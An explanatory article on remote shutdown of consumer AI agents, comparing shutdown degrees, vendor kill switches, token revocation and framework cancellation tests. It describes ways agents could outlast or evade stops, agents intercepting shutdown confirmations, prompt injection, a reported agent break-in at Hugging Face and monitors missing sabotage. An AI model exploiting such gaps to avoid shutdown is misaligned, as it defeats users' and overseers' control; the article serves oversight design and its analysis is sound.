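# Remote shutdown of consumer AI agents and identity checks before deactivation

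## What shutting down a consumer AI agent involves

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that acts for a private person through that person's accounts, devices or payment methods. While a chatbot can answer a question about train times, an agent can also log in to the railway's website, buy the ticket and enter the trip in its user's calendar. An agent may work for hours with nobody watching, so its user sometimes needs to stop it remotely, as does the provider, the company that runs the agent and its model. A shutdown control is any means by which a person or company can stop a running agent. It is popularly called a "kill switch", a term from factory machinery. That name is slightly misleading because large AI systems have no single plug to pull, as The Indian Express (2026) pointed out.

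Shutdown became a practical question for ordinary users in 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in January, was hard for people without programming experience to set up, according to Forbes BiH's *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom*, but Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on 8 September, needs no technical skill. Muse reached about 2.8 million installs in 12 days, according to an Apptopia estimate in Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. Instinct, an assistant that people text or phone, reportedly passed 100,000 users by mid-September, although OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp* still describes it as an invitation-only beta.

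### The parts of an agent and where they run

The model is the trained neural network at the centre of an agent. It takes in text (and often images) and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox on its own. Ordinary software around the model carries out the actions. The software sends the model the user's request and any background the task needs, and the model proposes a next step, such as searching the inbox for a hotel confirmation. The software performs that step and sends back the result, and the model proposes another. This repeats until the task is finished or the user has to approve something.

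Stopping an agent first means breaking this loop. A provider normally serves the same model to many customers, so to stop one person's agent it would stop the software that runs on that person's behalf rather than switch off the model.

The loop depends on what the agent keeps between tasks. Memory holds the user's preferences, past conversations and sometimes copies of messages. Access tokens are digital keys, usually short-lived, that let software act in an account without the password. Many agents can also use stored passwords and payment cards. Muse, for instance, uses passwords kept in secure storage that it cannot read, and pays with single-use card numbers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

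Scheduled tasks are instructions to start the loop at a set time or after some event, for example to summarise the inbox every morning. A shutdown command that ends only the current task does not prevent the next scheduled one from starting. Connected services are the outside mailboxes, shops and banks in which the agent acts for its user. Other companies run these services and keep their own records of what the agent has ordered or sent.

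In a cloud design, everything except the connected services runs on computers that the provider owns or rents. Each Muse agent has its own virtual machine, a software emulation of a complete computer, which contains a browser, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer sitting on Meta's servers. The phone app mainly gives the user access to that machine, so Muse keeps working after the app is closed, which Meta advertises as a benefit. MuleRun, whose agents also work on a hosted computer, tells its users that scheduled tasks run with the browser closed, as long as the hosted computer is on.

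Closing the app or switching off the phone may therefore not stop the agent. The user has to get a command through to the provider's machine, while the provider can halt that machine whenever it chooses. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. That should keep Meta from reading what is inside, but whoever controls the hardware can still turn the machine off.

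An agent can also run as a program on the user's own machine, as OpenClaw does when its user gives it access to a personal computer and accounts. Anyone at that computer can close the program or unplug the network cable without any company's permission. Stopping the program remotely is harder because no provider directly controls it, so the user must have set up remote access beforehand.

Even then, the model often runs in a company's data centre, and that company can refuse the program's requests. Refusal achieves less if the software can easily switch to another model. The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* describes one agent, Hermes, that supports several model providers and can run in several places. The model can also run on the user's machine. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with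 Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for local use, including in personal assistants. If both the software and the model run at home, people other than the owner can readily intervene from a distance only through the connected services, which remain under outside control.

### Four degrees of shutdown

A user who wants an agent to "stop" might mean several things. The table compares four by what each halts and what it leaves behind. Companies use these words loosely, so a button marked "disconnect" or "remove" may do more or less than its label suggests.

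| Degree | What stops | What stays in place | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent's work, for the time being | Memory, settings and, usually, access tokens | The user resumes the agent |
| Revocation | The agent's use of a particular account, service or tool | The agent, its memory and its access to everything else | The user grants permission again |
| Deactivation | The whole agent | Memory and data, plus any access tokens that nobody has revoked | Someone with authority restores the agent |
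| Deletion | The whole agent, permanently | Records at other companies, such as orders and sent mail | It cannot be undone |

Pause and deactivation can look identical from the outside, since in both cases the agent does nothing and its data survive. Hostman's *Suspend and Remove Agents*, a help page for businesses that put chat agents on their websites, describes a typical pause: requests to a suspended agent return an error, and the owner can start it again later. Pause and deactivation differ in who can restart the agent. Anyone with access to the controls can resume a paused agent, including whoever finds Ana's phone if she loses it unlocked. A deactivated agent can return to work only after a further decision.

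A pause can also stop less than the user expects. MuleRun lets people pause a single scheduled task, but the hosted computer keeps running and the other tasks stay active.

Revoking an agent's access stops it from collecting more data, but it may already have copied what it needed. According to Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026), Instinct's privacy policy of 17 November 2026 says that when a user disconnects Google Workspace (Google's mail, calendar and file services), the company stops using and keeping the data it obtained directly from there, unless the law requires otherwise. When a user disconnects other services, Instinct stops receiving new data but may keep earlier data, and the user has to request its deletion separately. The policy followed complaints from early users, some of whom said that Instinct had summarised their emails after they withdrew access,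 as SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reported.

Deleting an agent can also leave data behind. Microsoft warns people who uninstall an agent from its Copilot app that prompts they saved with the agent will remain in a separate gallery. This kind of uninstall is more like removing an agent from a list than erasing it and its memory. Training is even harder to reverse. Instinct's users can opt out of having their data used for future training, with some exceptions, but the company says it may keep using models it has already trained on their information. Deleting an agent also doesn't necessarily cancel the permissions that connected services have on record for it, which is a reason to revoke access before deleting the agent.

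### Who can hold a shutdown control

The user is the obvious party to hold the power to shut down an agent, since the user's money and correspondence are at stake. Cloud agents generally come with some way to disconnect accounts. The provider also holds this power, and it has the most direct control over a cloud agent because it operates the computer on which the agent runs. It may use that control without any request from the user. For example, MuleRun's hosted computers go to sleep when a subscription expires, which stops scheduled tasks.

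It is not always clear whether the provider or the user should have the last word. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raised the issue for businesses, where either the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer might claim the right to shut an agent down. Private users have no such officer, and if a provider deactivates an agent over its user's objections, or declines to deactivate it when asked, the user can only go to the connected services one by one.

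Those services can also block an agent on their own initiative, but this does not stop it from acting elsewhere. In September 2026 the restaurant-booking service Resy deactivated the account of an investor whose Instinct agent had been contacting it hundreds of times an hour, according to a CNN report recounted by Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software. The deactivation also kept the investor from logging in himself, though Resy later reinstated the account. Instinct signs in with its user's credentials and does not identify itself as software, so a website has trouble blocking the agent without also blocking the person. A security specialist interviewed by IT Brew recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. A service could then revoke the agent's access without revoking the customer's.

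Public authorities are the last group that might shut down a consumer agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. The Indian Express reports that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security shut systems off when necessary, and that the bill had stalled by September. Its sponsors intend it for emergencies, not for one household's misbehaving assistant. An order to halt a widely used model would presumably stop every consumer agent that depends on it, including those working properly.

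### Forged stops and failed stops

One way a shutdown control can fail is by accepting a forged stop, which is a shutdown request from someone with no right to make it. The Indian Express mentions the large-scale version, in which hackers gain control of a kill switch and use it. For a consumer agent, the forger might be a thief with a stolen phone or a former partner who still knows the password. A fraudster might also want to shut down an agent that watches the victim's account for unusual payments.

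A failed stop is a legitimate shutdown request that is refused, delayed or not fully carried out. A user who has lost her phone may be unable to log in, or may not reach customer support until the next day. The provider may also accept her request promptly and stop the current task but overlook a scheduled one.

Identity checks involve a tradeoff between refusing rightful users and obeying impostors. A provider that obeyed every shutdown request would never turn away the rightful user, but it would also obey every impostor. Requiring a passport each time would catch most impostors, but some rightful users would have to wait while their agents kept running. Not every failed shutdown results from this tradeoff. If a stop command fails to stop a scheduled task, the provider can fix that engineering fault without making it easier for impostors to shut down agents.

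The damage also depends on how complete the shutdown is. The user may lose a few hours of an agent's work to a forged pause request, but a forged deletion request can destroy memory she has built up over months. A provider could reasonably ask for less proof before a pause than before a deletion.

Authentication checks that someone controls the credentials tied to an existing account, such as a password or a registered phone. Identity proofing checks that someone is a particular real person, for example by comparing their face with a passport. A thief who has both the phone and the password can pass authentication but would probably fail identity proofing, while the phone's owner may fail authentication but pass identity proofing. Security standards use assurance levels to grade the confidence that each check provides.

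A passport can show that the woman at the counter is Ana, but not that a particular agent belongs to her. To confirm that, the provider must have already linked the account to her legal identity, which it may not have done if she signed up with only a nickname and a phone number.

Agents pose a further difficulty because they may have access to the route the provider uses to confirm a shutdown request. A separate channel is one the agent cannot read, write to or block, and email often fails this test. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* observes that an agent that can fetch a one-time login code from Gmail can also read the rest of the inbox. If it can send and delete mail too, it could in principle answer a confirmation message or delete it before the user sees it. A text message to the user's phone looks safer, unless the user habitually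 passes codes to the agent. Fingerprint describes Instinct asking its users for such codes when a website requires one, and then entering them.

### Ana's agent at 12:00

Suppose Ana's agent runs in its provider's cloud. It reads and sends her email and holds a payment card. It has placed an order with an online shop, which will ship it later. At 12:00, Ana wants to stop the agent.

If Ana pauses the agent, it stops working, but her mailbox access token and card details probably remain stored for use when someone resumes it. If she only revokes its access to her mail, it can no longer email anyone in her name but can still spend her money. Deactivation would deal with both problems for as long as it lasts, if it covers scheduled tasks. Deletion goes furthest, but the agent's memory may contain the only convenient record of what it bought and where, which Ana would want to retrieve first.

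None of these steps cancels the order. It is an in-flight action, meaning that the agent started it before the stop and another system can still complete it. The shop has no reason to know that the agent was stopped at 12:00, and it will send the goods unless Ana or someone acting for her cancels the purchase there. Mail that the agent sent at 11:59 is even harder to undo because it has already arrived.

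At noon, the provider receives only a request, and it cannot be sure that Ana sent it. If the request comes by email from her address, the agent or anyone who has broken into her mailbox could have written it. If a caller on a stranger's phone says that she is Ana and that a thief has taken hers, she may be telling the truth, but an impostor would say the same thing.

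## The shutdown controls that companies offer

Ana's options at 12:00 depend on which agent she uses. Gemini Agent is an experimental feature for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan in the United States. It uses a remote web browser and connected apps such as Gmail, and Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains how to interrupt it. ChatGPT's agent mode was similar, but OpenAI has withdrawn it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work, but still describes the old controls.

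The table compares these two with Muse, Instinct and OpenClaw. The Muse entries come from Meta's launch announcement, so the app may have more controls. "Not checked" means a control may or may not exist.

| Agent | Stop button | Scheduled tasks | Disconnecting services | Deletion | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | None mentioned | The user can see planned actions; no instructions for cancelling them | At any time, service by service | The user can tell Muse to "forget" particular things; no time limit given | None mentioned |
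| Instinct | Not checked | Not checked | Possible, but the company may keep earlier data | On request for most earlier data; time limit not checked | Not checked |
| ChatGPT agent mode (withdrawn) | The user could interrupt a task or take over the browser | The user could pause or delete each one | App permissions in settings; website logins separately | Deleted chats and screenshots go within 90 days | To delete the account: a signed-in session, the account's email address and the word "DELETE" |
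| Gemini Agent | "Stop response" or "Take control" | Users manage them in a list, but may be unable to stop one that runs while they are offline | App connections in settings; website logins separately | The user can delete saved browser data; no time limit given | A signed-in account; nothing further mentioned |
| OpenClaw | The owner can close the program; other commands not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Anyone who can use the computer can close the program |

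Gemini Agent has two buttons. "Stop response" ends what Gemini is doing in the chat. "Take control" pauses the task and gives the user the browser until she hands it back and taps "Resume". ChatGPT's agent mode had a similar takeover command, which users also needed for entering passwords, because ChatGPT took no screenshots while they were in control. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, may have different controls.

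Both buttons work best when the user is watching. Google warns that if a scheduled action runs while the user is offline, she may not be able to stop Gemini from completing a task she didn't intend. It advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, although Gemini waits for confirmation before finishing some browser tasks. OpenAI gave users a page listing all their recurring tasks. Ana would have needed to visit that page as well as stop the task in front of her.

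Even after a user disconnects the Gmail app, Gemini may still use Gmail in the browser if asked. The browser also saves cookies, small files that keep the user signed in to websites, for later sessions. To shut Gemini out of her mailbox, Ana would need to disconnect the app and then delete the saved browser data with a separate button in the settings. ChatGPT's agent mode also kept cookies.

According to Meta, users can choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it, and they can change this later. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that Instinct's terms of service let the company keep using data it has already indexed. The newer privacy policy described earlier makes an exception for Google Workspace.

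OpenAI promises to remove agent-mode chats and their screenshots within 90 days of the user deleting them, but its page *How to delete your account* gives 30 days for deleted chats in general, with some exceptions. The screenshots can show any website the agent had open, including a bank's.

Where companies describe identity checks, the checks are light. Typing an email address and "DELETE" protects against an accidental click, but a thief with Ana's unlocked laptop could easily do it. Google requires a signed-in personal account to use Gemini Agent and mentions no further check before a stop. Neither Google's page nor Meta's announcement explains how a user who cannot sign in could stop her agent, which is when the provider would most need another way to recognise her.

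### Where an administrator can intervene

Businesses that run many agents can buy separate shutdown products, and several vendors have published how theirs work. Ana can't buy these for her household, but a consumer provider could build the same controls into its own service. The products differ mainly in whether they cut off the agent's permission to enter accounts, its access to a model, or the running program and its network connection.

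Okta, which sells software for managing logins, works on permissions. Its "kill switch" is a procedure that an administrator carries out by hand in three steps:

1. Disable the agent's record, the entry that identifies it in the company's directory.
2. Disable the linked application, through which the agent gets its access.
3. Disable the associated authorization server, the software that issues access tokens.

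After all three steps, the agent cannot obtain new tokens. Tokens it already holds keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them. The procedure does not stop the agent's program, which can continue any work that doesn't need a new token.

Okta's system does not let anyone deactivate an agent's only active credential, according to Okta's *Manage an AI agent*, so an administrator cannot stop an agent by taking away its credentials. Companies can link one application to several agents, so disabling that application to stop one agent could cut off others that are working properly.

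MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, lets administrators cut an agent off from its model. Agents send their requests to the model through a proxy, and each request carries a token that identifies the agent. When an administrator quarantines an agent, the proxy blocks its requests. This breaks the loop in which the model proposes steps and the agent's software completes them, because the software can no longer get the next step from the model.

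According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, customers must prepare for quarantine by registering every agent, giving each one an identity that appears in its tokens, and installing the kill-switch policy on each proxy separately. A proxy without the policy will keep serving a quarantined agent. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and only staff with permission to change the company's proxy settings can install it.

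MuleSoft goes further in its launch post, where it claims that quarantine blocks an agent at every proxy simultaneously and that neighbouring agents will also refuse its requests. Judging by the documentation, this could be true only for a customer who has installed the policy everywhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also quotes the company as saying that the "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Neither the launch post nor the documentation reports a test of this. An agent that could reach another model without going through a proxy would presumably escape the block.

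CrowdStrike is a security company whose monitoring software already runs on its customers' computers. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an administrator can use the company's AI Kill Switch to stop a running agent, prevent it from relaunching on a chosen computer or group of computers, and block it from the customer's network. Without the block on relaunching, a scheduled task could start the agent again a few minutes later.

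Reports differ on how much of this worked at launch. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* relays the company's statements that the tool is available immediately and can terminate an agent where it runs. TechRadar reports that the tool initially stops execution at the gateway, with the endpoint (the computer itself) to follow "soon". If so, an agent blocked at the gateway might still be running on someone's laptop and could keep changing local files.

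The product also has to find an agent before it can stop it. CrowdStrike says that its platform lists approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS computers, along with who deployed them, and that its protection extends to cloud services and browsers. But an employee's personal Muse agent runs on Meta's servers, where the employer cannot install anything. The employer could probably block such an agent from company systems but not shut it down.

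Connected services can also intervene by closing the customer's account. Resy, which deactivated the account of the investor mentioned earlier, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

Meta has already built a component into Muse that could serve as a provider's shutdown control. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine but is separate from Muse at the system level. Muse's actions cannot reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. Meta presents this as a check on individual actions, and its announcement does not describe a setting that blocks all of them. If Sentinel did refuse every action, Muse could still make plans but could not send, buy or book anything.

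### Stopping one agent or many

MuleSoft argues that on most platforms, an administrator can stop a faulty agent only by shutting down the runtime, the shared software on which the agents run. This takes several minutes and stops every healthy agent too. MuleSoft says its own product can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. Its documentation, however, gives instructions only for quarantining an agent.

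MintMCP's gateway connects agents to outside tools. *Operational controls*, from MintMCP, describes a deliberately broad switch that disables the gateway for an entire organisation. Every tool call through the gateway then fails, whether it uses a person's login or an agent's own, and sessions already under way fail at their next request. The switch, found under "Danger zone" in the settings, doesn't affect tools that an agent reaches by another route.

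A targeted stop causes the least disruption to other users, but the administrator has to know which agent to stop. MuleSoft's policy compares identifiers character by character, so a mistyped identifier would block nothing. A service-wide stop doesn't require identifying individual agents. If a malicious email were tricking thousands of consumer agents into forwarding their users' mail, the provider might reasonably halt all its agents first and work out later which ones had read the email. In the meantime, unaffected customers' agents could miss rent payments or fail to rebook cancelled flights.

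Ana's request at 12:00 calls for a targeted stop, since nobody else's agent is involved. A forged request to stop her agent would mainly harm her, but a forged service-wide stop would affect every customer, so it makes sense to let far fewer people order that kind of stop.

Some researchers propose building the broadest control into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation, so that withdrawing it would cut off an AI system's computing power. According to Axios, the centre says that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Disabling chips would be a poor way to stop one person's assistant, because many customers' agents can share the same chips.

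### Manual and automatic triggers

Most of these products leave the decision to shut down an agent to a person. Okta states that suspicious behaviour does not trigger its kill switch. The company advises customers who want a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and write down the steps staff should follow. It plans to add automatic triggers, but no current release has them.

MuleSoft issues warnings automatically but leaves it to a person to stop the agent. Its detection policy can check for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra privileges, and prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or message that trick an agent into doing something its user did not ask for). Customers can also write their own rules, but the policy detects nothing if they select no rules. The agent keeps running until someone reviews the warning and chooses to quarantine it, which could take longer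 on a weekend.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a shutdown control that can act without a human decision. ServiceNow makes software for managing office work, in which an agent can start automatically when a record, such as a support ticket, meets some condition. A badly written condition can start the agent repeatedly on the same record, and the customer pays each time. The system checks daily for at least 25 records that have each started the agent five times within 24 hours. If it finds that many three days in a row, it can disable the condition.

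With those settings, the agent would run at least 375 times before the system intervened (five runs for each of 25 records, on each of three days). Even then, the system would only send warning emails unless the customer had turned on enforcement, which ServiceNow leaves off by default. This may be a sensible way to limit a bill, but it would be much too slow to stop an agent that was emptying a bank account.

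A faster trigger would make more mistakes if it relied on the same kind of evidence. The Instinct agent that contacted Resy hundreds of times an hour would probably have exceeded any reasonable limit on repeated requests, but so might an agent trying to get its user onto the last flight before a storm. According to TechRadar, Trust3 AI's Agent DOS can automatically stop an agent when its security score falls below a set threshold. How often such a system wrongly stops an agent depends on how well the score separates harmful behaviour from unusual but legitimate behaviour.

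MuleSoft argues that mistaken stops matter less when they are easy to reverse. It claims that its restore command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the stop, so a false alarm interrupts the agent for only a few seconds. In practice, the agent also stays stopped until someone notices the error, and it misses whatever it would have done in that time. Still, reversibility is a good reason to let an automatic system pause an agent but not delete one.

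OpenAI has adopted a rule for its own staff that falls between manual and automatic control. It overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning an agent writes out as it works and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports.

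OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident, and it is easier to design a monitor to catch a known attack than to catch a new one.

### Knowing when to use the switch

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks the attention given to kill switches may be misplaced. A brake "doesn't tell you when to press it", he told Cybernews in response to CrowdStrike's launch. In his view, the harder problems are identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did.

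Results from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support him on detection. The company used automated monitoring to look for sabotage in 40 simulated attacks, with ten monitoring trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios. People designed these attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often monitoring would miss ordinary faults in a consumer agent. But they do show that an off switch that depended on this monitoring would often have gone unused, even if the switch itself worked perfectly.

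Ana has only one agent to watch, which gives her an advantage over a company's security team. Meta says Muse gives its user a complete audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. This could help Ana notice a strange purchase before it goes through, but only if she looks at the trail, and people use agents largely so that they don't have to check such things.

One reply to Parnes's objection is to limit an agent's permissions beforehand, so that less depends on noticing trouble in time. OpenAI advised users of agent mode to enable only the apps they needed for the current task and to avoid open-ended instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything." CrowdStrike sells a version of this approach that lets businesses specify which agents may run on their computers. If Ana's agent can read her mail but has no permission to send it, nobody needs to spot a fraudulent message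 and stop the agent from sending it.

Muse and Gemini Agent also request the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending a message or making a purchase. This limits the agents only if users read the requests. Techlicious reports that Anthropic found users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and that the company warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

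A fixed limit works even when the user is not paying attention, but it makes the agent less useful. If Ana forbade her agent to spend money, it could not order anything for her. She could instead give it a card with a low spending limit, which would cap her losses while she tried to stop it.

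## Why an agent's work can continue after a stop command

After a user presses stop, a provider can truthfully report that it has cancelled the agent's task, ended its program and revoked its access token, even though the agent's work is continuing elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that puts a message in a queue (a stored list of jobs that survives a restart) and makes a reservation with an outside company. The agent's controller then gets a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the token and sees that the program has ended. But the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker program on another computer can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a booking.

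### Cancelled tasks and ended programs

A cancellation is only a request to the computer doing the work. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Under its July 2026 version, the receiver may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems. A2A, a protocol through which agents give tasks to one another, likewise guarantees only an attempt to stop the work. Zhu and Wang accept that cancellation has to work this way, because a remote service may already be unable to undo the work.

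The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. A service can often discard a task that it hasn't yet accepted. Once accepted, the task may have its own entry in a queue. A running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and one that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation arrives.

Seeing the program end is better evidence, but it only shows that this one program has stopped. Suppose Ana's agent has scheduled an email for 15:00 through a mail service. The service holds the message and will send it even if the agent has ended. A scheduled job on another computer can also continue without the agent, as can a webhook, which is a standing instruction for one service to contact another when something happens. A webhook could even start a new copy of the agent.

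*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how the harness, the software around the model, should handle a stop command. Once the harness accepts the command, it should start no new tools, send nothing more to the model, and stop any helper agents. It should also withdraw open approval requests, because a user might otherwise tap "approve" on an old notification and trigger a purchase after the stop. Tests cover all of these properties, although one stop test failed once in ten runs and nobody found the cause.

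Giving the model a true account of the stop afterward is still an open problem. If Ana resumes her agent, that account must show whether a payment never started or started and didn't finish. Otherwise, the agent might pay twice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes one fault of this kind, in which a stop closes an approval request and the harness then sends the model a message that the request was "denied, do not retry". The model would treat this as Ana's refusal of that purchase, when she had only stopped the agent.

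### Revoked tokens

How quickly revoking a token takes effect depends on how the connected service checks it. If the service checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect immediately. Alternatively, the issuer can include an expiry time in the token and sign it digitally, so that the service can check the signature and time itself. This is faster and works even when the service cannot reach the issuer, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires because it doesn't check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A service that checks with the issuer only occasionally and reuses the last result in between can also accept a revoked token, but only until its next check.

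Suppose Ana's agent received a 60-minute token for her mailbox at 11:50, and the mail service checks the token locally. If the provider revokes it at 12:00, the mail service will still accept it until 12:50.

Those 50 minutes matter only if the agent's program is still running or someone else has a copy of the token, since a token does nothing by itself. Agents increasingly give credentials to other agents, so another program may hold the token. Ana's agent might ask a helper agent to compare hotel prices and give it access to her mail to find her travel dates. The helper might then pass part of the job to another agent, possibly at a different company.

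*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem. It is hardest with token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent make a more restricted copy of its own token without contacting the issuer. This is a good way to give a helper less power than the main agent, but if Ana revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately revoke every copy down the chain.

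Alternatively, each helper can get its token from a central server, which can narrow the permission at each step. This makes revocation simpler, but every handover has to wait for the server. South also describes standards for notifying other services of a revocation. The Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify one another of security events almost immediately, and OpenID Provider Commands would let the company that handles a login send other services commands such as "Unauthorize". Both work only if the receiving service has implemented them, and a small online shop may well not have.

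### Permission that lapses unless renewed

A provider can make an agent's permission short-lived, so that access lapses unless the provider keeps renewing it. The provider can then stop the agent without reaching every holder of a token. If Ana's provider renews permission every 5 minutes and stops at 12:00, the agent's access lapses by 12:05, even if the mail service is never notified of the stop.

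The table shows what this would change for Ana. It assumes that a helper's permission depends on the same renewals as the main agent's.

| What the agent leaves behind at 12:00 | 60-minute tokens that services check locally | Permission renewed every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own mailbox token, issued at 11:50 | Works until 12:50 | Lapses by 12:05 |
| A helper's token, issued at 11:58 | Works until 12:58 | Lapses by 12:05 |
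| An email that the mail service holds for 15:00 | Goes out at 15:00 | Goes out at 15:00 |
| An order that the shop accepted at 11:55 for dispatch at 18:00 | Ships at 18:00 | Ships at 18:00 |

Short renewal periods don't help with the last two rows, because the shop and the mail service no longer need the agent's permission. Ana still has six hours to get the shop to cancel the order.

Short renewal intervals make agents more vulnerable to failures of the network or the renewal service. Suppose the service is down for 10 minutes, and agents renew at the last moment, spread evenly over time. About one in six agents with 60-minute tokens would lose access during the failure, compared with all agents with 5-minute tokens. Some would stop partway through a task, such as after booking a flight but before booking the hotel. Shorter intervals also create more traffic. A provider with a million agents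 would handle about 3,300 renewals a second at 5-minute intervals, compared with about 280 at 60-minute intervals.

If the provider automatically extended everyone's permission during a failure, anyone able to cut the connection, perhaps including the agent, could keep that permission in force. A more sensible compromise might be to let permission to spend money expire quickly and let permission to read a calendar last longer, since little harm is done if a calendar search is wrongly interrupted or continues for an hour.

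In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room for its own research systems. It checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI evidently would rather halt every research job than let one run unsupervised. A consumer provider might not, because all its customers would lose their agents at once.

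Control Room also keeps local copies of recent permission checks to cope with the number of requests, so a job can keep its access to the model for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it. That figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent measurements. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. For comparison, in September 2026 staff needed about two and a half hours to shut down a research run by hand after it failed to stop automatically, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The job's program may also continue to run after the stop, though it can't get anything more from the model.

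Even 35 seconds may be too long for a fast agent. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate commands within seconds, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio before its owner can react. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, either in addition to or instead of limiting how long it lasts. If Ana's agent holds a credential good for one purchase, it can make at most one purchase even if the revocation arrives late. But someone has to count the uses, and a shop that checks tokens locally cannot tell whether the agent has already used the same token elsewhere.

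### Tests of agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model in a loop and provides functions to pause or cancel that loop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these functions do what their names suggest in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, LangGraph.js (its JavaScript version), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

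To test cancellation, Khan wrote small programs that used no AI model. In each one, a tool performed a single action, represented by a line in a log. The program started the tool, cancelled the run and waited. Khan defined failure before each test. The stop failed if the line appeared in the log after the framework had reported the cancellation. A similar test used a time limit instead of a cancellation.

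| Framework | Action completed after cancellation? | Action completed after a time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes for blocking tools; no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes for blocking tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes for blocking tools; no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes for blocking tools; no for asynchronous ones | No; it refuses to set a limit on blocking tools |
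| CrewAI | Yes for blocking tools | The action completes first, and only then does the framework report the time limit |
| LangGraph.js | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

A blocking tool runs from start to finish on a separate thread (a strand of execution within the program), which the framework cannot interrupt. An asynchronous tool regularly returns control to the program, and in Python a cancellation can take effect at those moments. JavaScript doesn't allow this, which is why LangGraph.js also failed to cancel asynchronous tools. A developer who rewrites a tool for ordinary reasons could therefore lose the ability to cancel it.

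All six frameworks failed at least one cancellation test. The tests are pass-or-fail, so they show that work can continue after a stop but not how often it does for real users. The harm is limited because, in each case, one action that had already begun ran to its end. Khan ranks this as less serious than failures of approval requests, where the framework is supposed to wait for a person before acting.

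A framework may run several branches of a task in parallel. When one branch stops to ask for approval, the others continue, and the action the user wanted to control can go through on another branch before the user clicks "reject". In Khan's tests with live models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3, 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

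Khan chose tasks for those runs that tend to make models propose several actions at once, so 18 percent is not an estimate for everyday use. On a set of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, the models never combined a controlled action with a harmless lookup in any of 71 relevant steps, although GPT-4o sometimes proposed two consequential actions together. The models are no longer the newest, but newer ones would not necessarily do better. Whenever a model proposed a controlled action together with a harmless lookup, the framework let the controlled action through.

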